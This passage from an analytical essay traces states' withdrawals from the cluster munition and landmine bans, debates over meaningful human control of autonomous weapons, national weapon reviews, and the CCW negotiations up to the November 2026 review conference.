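Several of Russia's neighbours have since made that choice. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its government argued that it could not safely give up a weapon that Russia was using in Ukraine. Later that year Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the 1997 Mine Ban Convention. They said that the military threat from Russia had grown and that their forces needed every available means of defence. Finland's leaders stressed their country's long border with Russia, which had never joined the treaty. Ukraine declared that it was suspending its obligations under the mine ban, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

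These governments did not deny that the weapons harm civilians, and several promised to keep respecting international humanitarian law. They argued from military need, and so returned to weighing usefulness against humanity, which Rappert and Moyes thought the Oslo Process had escaped. Rosert's letter points to a possible weakness in the cluster munition ban: its supporters had seldom disputed that the weapons were useful, so a frightened government did not have to overturn a settled view that they were not. Yet campaigners had disputed the usefulness of landmines, and more states left that treaty. The comparison is not a fair test, because Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined the cluster munition ban and so could not leave it.

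Most members have stayed in both treaties, but the states that left were among those with the most reason to expect a war. Their departures show that a reversed burden of proof binds a government only as long as the government accepts the presumption behind it.

### From banning a machine to requiring human control

In 2012 Moyes and Nash called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In April 2013, as NGOs launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the NGO Article 36 added a call for a positive legal duty to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. British ministers had recently said their weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 asked what this assurance meant, much as Rappert had once asked what lay behind ministers' talk of the "right balance".

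A ban on autonomous weapons has to define the forbidden machine, while a duty of control sets out what people must do, whichever machine they use. The difference matters for a missile battery that its crew can switch between manual and automatic fire. The hardware is the same in both modes, so a ban would have to apply to a setting. A duty of control would require someone to understand the attack and decide on it, and pressing a button would not be enough. In 2016 Article 36 listed what it thought control required: predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, time for a person to act or intervene, and accountability afterwards. Even a system whose targets officers must approve could fail that standard if they had only seconds to check each one.

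Rosert returned to these questions in 2020 with Frank Sauer, a security researcher. They argued that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had copied too much from the campaign against landmines. A landmine is a recognisable object that causes a recognisable injury, and campaigners could show photographs of people who had lost legs. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. An autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely piloted one, and its victims' wounds would look the same. Rosert and Sauer also thought the term "killer robots" attracted attention but made the problem sound like science fiction.

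Rosert and Sauer's most serious criticism was of the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers. This had been a powerful argument against mines, which explode under anyone. But software may improve, and if a machine someday distinguishes better than a frightened young soldier does, the objection becomes an argument for using it. Rosert and Sauer recommended appealing to human dignity instead, because they thought a machine violates it by deciding to kill, however accurate the machine is. They also wanted the law to require human control, and advised the campaign to stay within the CCW while challenging its practice of deciding by consensus.

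Sauer belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that opposes these weapons, so this was advice from an ally. Part of the advice was already out of date, because Article 36 had proposed a duty of control seven years earlier. Rosert and Sauer acknowledged that the wider campaign had begun to adopt the idea in its 2019 paper on a future treaty. The claim about civilians is still useful against a system that is bad at telling them from combatants today, even if it cannot support a permanent ban. The argument from dignity does not weaken as software improves, but it has other difficulties. Relatives of people killed by a badly aimed shell may not feel that the gunner respected the victims' dignity, and no test could settle the matter for a government that disagrees.

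A duty of control could do some of what the Vienna draft did for cluster munitions. If the law presumed that an attack without human control was unacceptable, an army would have to show who had exercised control and how. Such a duty would be harder to enforce than Article 2(2)(c), though. An inspector can count and weigh the submunitions in a shell, but there is no agreed measure of what makes control "meaningful", a word Rosert and Sauer themselves found fuzzy. Two governments could promise the same control and give their officers very different amounts of time to exercise it.

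## Official weapon reviews and the international forum

Until states agree on a common measure, each government decides for itself how much control its officers need over an attack. It has similar freedom when it checks whether a new weapon is lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires this check whenever a state develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. According to the ICRC, the aim is to keep out weapons that would always be unlawful and restrict those that would sometimes be unlawful. For example, a reviewer might clear a new incendiary shell for use against bunkers in open country but not in towns.

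A state that skips the review breaches its obligations to the other members of the Protocol, but the treaty does not specify who should carry out the review or how, and no international body checks the result. As Rappert and colleagues note, the jurist Antonio Cassese pointed out in 1979 that states need not publish their reviews, so other members cannot verify that any took place. In 2006 the ICRC issued a guide to which weapons states should review, what data they should consider and where in government the reviewers might sit, but states do not have to follow it. Many members appear not to review their weapons, although the United States does so without having joined the Protocol.

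### Collingridge's dilemma and the comparison with medicines

Any review of a weapon before it enters service faces a problem that David Collingridge described for technology in general in 1980. Controls are easy to introduce early, but nobody can yet point to the harm that would justify them. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is entrenched and controls are expensive. Suppose an army is designing a drone that picks its own targets. In the first year it could drop that feature by changing a specification, but it has no record of mistakes to justify the change. Ten years later it may have a long record of mistakes, but it may also have thousands of drones and many officers who have built their careers on them.

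Collingridge recommended responding to this dilemma by staying flexible, so that a bad choice remains easy to reverse, rather than by trying to forecast better, as people usually do. Rappert and his co-authors think forecasts are especially unreliable for weapons, because people disagree even about what counts as a harm, and the dead cannot be compensated. They therefore want reviewers to include outside experts, share what they learn and review the weapon again after an army has used it.

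The article's model for this is the approval of medicines. After the widespread use of CS smoke, a tear gas, in Northern Ireland in the late 1960s, the British government appointed the Himsworth Committee to examine its effects. The committee concluded that officials approving such chemicals should treat them more like medical drugs than weapons. The article concedes that the exact meaning of this is open to question, but interprets it as requiring at least tests before deployment that outsiders can scrutinise, and monitoring afterwards, much as doctors report bad reactions to a new drug. The government would also have to publish its evidence and the criteria it applied.

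The comparison with drug regulation fits chemical agents best. During the Moscow theatre siege of October 2002, Russian forces used a derivative of the anaesthetic fentanyl, and many hostages died. An anaesthetist adjusts the dose to the patient, which nobody can do for a hall full of people. The comparison fits artillery shells less well. A drug is supposed to help the person who takes it and can be tested on volunteers, but no army can run a trial on the civilians who might live near its targets. Drug regulators are also normally independent of drug companies, while a defence ministry reviews weapons it wants to buy.

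Monitoring after use carries over much better. It would have required defence ministries to measure the M85's failure rate in combat themselves instead of leaving that to an NGO.

### How states reviewed weapons in 2012

In 2012 Rappert and his co-authors counted seven states with formal review procedures whose details were public: Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Britain and the United States. They believed that Denmark, France and Germany also had procedures, but found no published details. Another thirteen states, including Russia, Switzerland and Brazil, had indicated that they might have a formal or informal process. Even if all 23 reviewed their weapons, most members of the Protocol had no publicly known procedure. Some states seemed to rely on larger military powers' reviews when they acquired weapons, although each state has a duty to conduct its own. In 2011 the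 ICRC reported that it knew of no state that had introduced a review procedure where it had none before, despite pledges some governments had made in 2007.

The authors also found that many of the states that did review weapons read the duty narrowly, in at least four ways:

- They mainly checked whether a weapon belonged to a category that a treaty already banned, and gave less weight to general rules such as the one on indiscriminate attacks.
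- They looked at the physical weapon and its normal use, and neglected the "means or methods" that Article 36 also covers.
- Some left the decision to military lawyers or other insiders who did not have to consult, for instance, a doctor.
- Most did not review a weapon again in light of what it had done in battle.

The second habit has some support in the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, which confines the review to a weapon's "normal or expected use". James Fry, a legal scholar whom the article cites, thought this too passive. He argued that because Article 36 covers use in "some or all circumstances", a state must consider foreseeable uses beyond the normal ones and review the weapon again when its use changes significantly. Britain narrowed its obligations more openly, with a formal reservation that the Protocol's new rules do not regulate or prohibit nuclear weapons.

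The evidence for these habits is patchier than the list suggests. States publish so little about their reviews that the authors could not easily know how many read the duty narrowly. This lack of information also affects their statement that there were few if any cases in which a national review found a weapon problematic and the state then promoted a new international standard. A review can succeed without the public ever hearing of it, as may happen when a ministry cancels a weapon or sends it back to the designers. But that protects people only from that one state's version of the weapon, and if another army builds the same thing, its reviewers have to start from scratch.

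### Cyber attacks, nanotechnology and software that changes

Some new technology never reaches the reviewers. A program that shuts down a power station may not count as a weapon under a narrow definition, or may come from an organisation outside the normal military process. The US Air Force had explicitly included cyber capabilities in its reviews by 2011, so this gap comes from how states interpret their duty to review weapons, and a government could close it by instructing its own staff to review such technology.

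Reviewers do not understand some other technologies well enough to predict their effects. The article's example is nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. Hitoshi Nasu and Thomas Faunce, who studied its military uses, warned that damage to health or the environment may become obvious only after armies have adopted a weapon. They also described the pressure on a military lawyer whose government has already spent heavily on the technology. Because the developers state its advantages with confidence while the long-term harm is uncertain, the lawyer may give the advantages more weight, in effect demanding more proof of the harm.

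Even reviewers who understand a technology may consider only its expected use and never review it again. If existing law allows the weapon or does not address it, only a new rule can help, no matter how good the review is.

Software makes it harder to say when a review is finished. Suppose lawyers approve a drone that recognises tanks, and a year later engineers retrain it to recognise trucks as well. The airframe and warhead are the same, but the drone may now attack a truck full of refugees. Somebody has to decide whether the retrained drone is a new weapon that needs a new review. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, Australia told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2023 that weapon reviews were "a critical guardrail" and announced a second expert workshop for 2024 on reviewing weapons with autonomous functions.

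By September 2026 governments still had not agreed on how to handle legal reviews of modified weapons. A CCW expert group had just agreed on a text about autonomous weapons, and members met the following week to prepare for November's review conference. In the United Nations' automatic transcript of that meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Ireland regretted that the text no longer mentioned the need for legal reviews after modification. France listed the same subject among the gaps that experts still had to fill. The United States said the group had needed more time to agree on when and how states should review modified systems. Both countries were on the 2012 paper's list of states known or thought to have formal review procedures, so experience with reviews had not settled the question.

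### The case for secrecy and national discretion

Governments have good reasons to keep parts of a review secret. An enemy who read how a missile recognises its target could learn how to fool it. Lawyers may also advise more frankly if they do not expect their doubts to be published. There is also a case for letting each state decide how to conduct its reviews, since a small state that buys a few weapons abroad does not need the bureaucracy of one that designs hundreds. At the September meeting, India reminded the others that states face different security realities. Russia accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control.

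These reasons justify withholding technical details, but not hiding whether a review took place. By 2012, seven states had made details of their procedures public, apparently without thinking this endangered their weapons. A ministry could also publish the legal questions it asked and any conditions it attached, while withholding the sensor data. Discretion causes a further problem when governments disagree about what the law means. Austria warned in September that "a myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law.

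Rappert and his co-authors thought an international body to scrutinise new weapons was politically implausible, so they asked states to coordinate more and share more information. In September 2026, India and the United States both proposed that governments exchange their national practices on autonomous weapons. The American proposal made the exchange voluntary. Such an exchange would be a modest advance on what Rappert and his co-authors saw in 2012. Governments could learn from one another, but an NGO might learn nothing, and a state with poor reviews could withhold them.

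### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

In 2012 the CCW was the only forum whose existing mandate could cover many kinds of weapon, and it gave NGOs relatively good access. But its consensus rule in practice lets any member block a decision. Rappert and his co-authors expected that a state might keep a subject it disliked off the agenda, and that any new ban that was discussed would face severe limits. In the short term, they thought, NGOs would probably have to build public concern about particular weapons and hope that this eventually led to the creation of a suitable forum.

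They need not have worried about getting autonomous weapons onto the agenda. CCW members took up the subject in 2013, the year NGOs launched their campaign. The successive mandates show how slowly the work then moved:

- In 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, members asked for an informal meeting of experts to discuss the questions the technology raised. Three such meetings followed, and a formal expert group replaced them after the 2016 review conference.
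- In 2021 they told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", in the wording recorded by the United Nations (2022).
- In 2023 they asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as a later United Nations (2025) document records.
- In November 2026 they decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The expert group's task has therefore moved from measures to the elements of an instrument and then to an instrument, but members have never told it to negotiate a treaty. After the 2021 decision, the NGO campaign Stop Killer Robots complained that the mandate fell "shockingly short" of what the world needed.

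Consensus also allowed states to obstruct the meetings themselves. Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that in November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if members restricted observers' participation, so the annual meeting had to proceed informally. The next year's annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors the talks for NGOs. Any one member could now block the access that the authors had counted among the CCW's strengths.

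Their fear about the agenda was justified in the case of another weapon. In September 2026 some delegations wanted the CCW to consider explosive weapons in towns, a subject on which Moyes had campaigned. Russia replied that members should discuss new issues only if these already enjoyed consensus, which would require general agreement before the discussions needed to build it.

### What each side wanted in 2026

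The expert group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It agreed for the first time on how to characterise a lethal autonomous weapon. The report also requires control and human judgment to ensure that attacks comply with the law. However, several delegations complained that parts of earlier drafts had been dropped. Brazil and Ireland cited the requirements that such weapons be reliable and predictable and that their use be traceable. Austria said that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

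By then most members wanted to negotiate. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, had counted more than 40 states in favour of negotiating on the draft text at the start of one session in 2026, and more than 70 by the end of the week. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members among the states in favour. At the September meeting Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, among others, opposed another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate. Panama proposed that the group meet for at most five days if it was going to repeat itself.

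The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had asked for a new protocol in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). In September its delegate wanted the negotiations to include bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on unpredictable ones. The delegate also told governments that the expert group's old mandate was over.

Russia said it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions, because existing law already applied in full and the weapons might even reduce harm. In a warmer statement, the United States praised the expert group's progress on control and human judgment. It asked for several more years of work, with more meetings and specialised subgroups, but not for a treaty. A government could make that request because it wants a careful technical text or because it wants to delay.

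### The November conference

In October Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the CCW committee, proposed that states complete a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, adds that seven countries had wanted a draft a year earlier. He also reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on 29 October, which he took as evidence of broad support for controls.

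The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended after four in the morning on 21 November. Midway through, Stop Killer Robots announced its count of supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. Diplomats told Reuters they had spent hours overnight arguing about a few words.

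The most detailed public account of the bargaining is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He writes for a newsletter published by Lex International and openly favours a treaty. Much of what he describes happened behind closed doors. By his account, the majority gave up the word "protocol" during the last night in the hope that Russia and the United States would agree. At about two in the morning the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

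The 128 members now have two years to draft an instrument, The Brussels Times reported in *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), but they left open whether it will be legally binding. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the agreement a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a pro-treaty country told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Members can still make the instrument a binding protocol, but only if nobody objects, and Russia went into the conference opposed to any new restriction. On 3 December the ICRC returned to the ban on weapons that target people in a post on its law and policy blog, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026).

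Rappert and his co-authors were right about new bans, though the prediction was a safe one, since the CCW was already struggling with cluster munitions when they wrote. Their advice to NGOs has worked only partly. Campaigners helped to build a large majority for a treaty, but that majority still has no forum where it can adopt the treaty. The delay also fits Collingridge's dilemma. The talks began when autonomous weapons were mostly a prospect, but in August 2026 the ICRC wrote that they were "already a reality", and Reuters mentioned alarm over their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

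### Consensus or another Oslo Process

The best argument for staying in the CCW is that a rule on autonomous weapons has to apply to the states that build them. Singapore said in September that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the most capable states did not join. India, South Korea and South Africa also wanted to keep the major powers involved. South Africa supported a treaty but warned against moving the talks elsewhere, because rival forums could deepen divisions between states. The CCW has also produced bans before, including one on blinding lasers.

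This approach led both Russia and the United States to accept the expert group's text, which calls for control and human judgment. Drafting a treaty without them could not have secured their agreement. But they risked less by taking part than the argument implies, because each could block whatever it disliked. A week after accepting the text, Russia said that states should decide for themselves what control looks like. In November, if Løvold's account is right, Russia used its participation to remove the mention of prohibitions.

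The Oslo Process went ahead without the biggest military powers and produced a treaty within sixteen months of its first conference. The treaty's members gave up cluster munitions, and campaigners could cite a clear rule that many states had accepted when they pressed other governments. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would at least settle what its own members may build and use. It would probably put less pressure on outsiders than the cluster munition ban does, because violations would be harder to prove from the wreckage. A treaty that began without the United States and Russia would therefore offer little immediate protection to people facing those countries' weapons, but a consensus text that restricts nobody would also offer them little.

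Some observers and former military officers told Reuters that states should be prepared to consider a process outside the CCW. The new mandate makes that harder to start, because wavering governments can argue that the experts should have their two years first. If the majority waits until the mandate ends, it will know whether Russia and the United States were willing to accept binding rules, but armies will have had two more years to buy the weapons.
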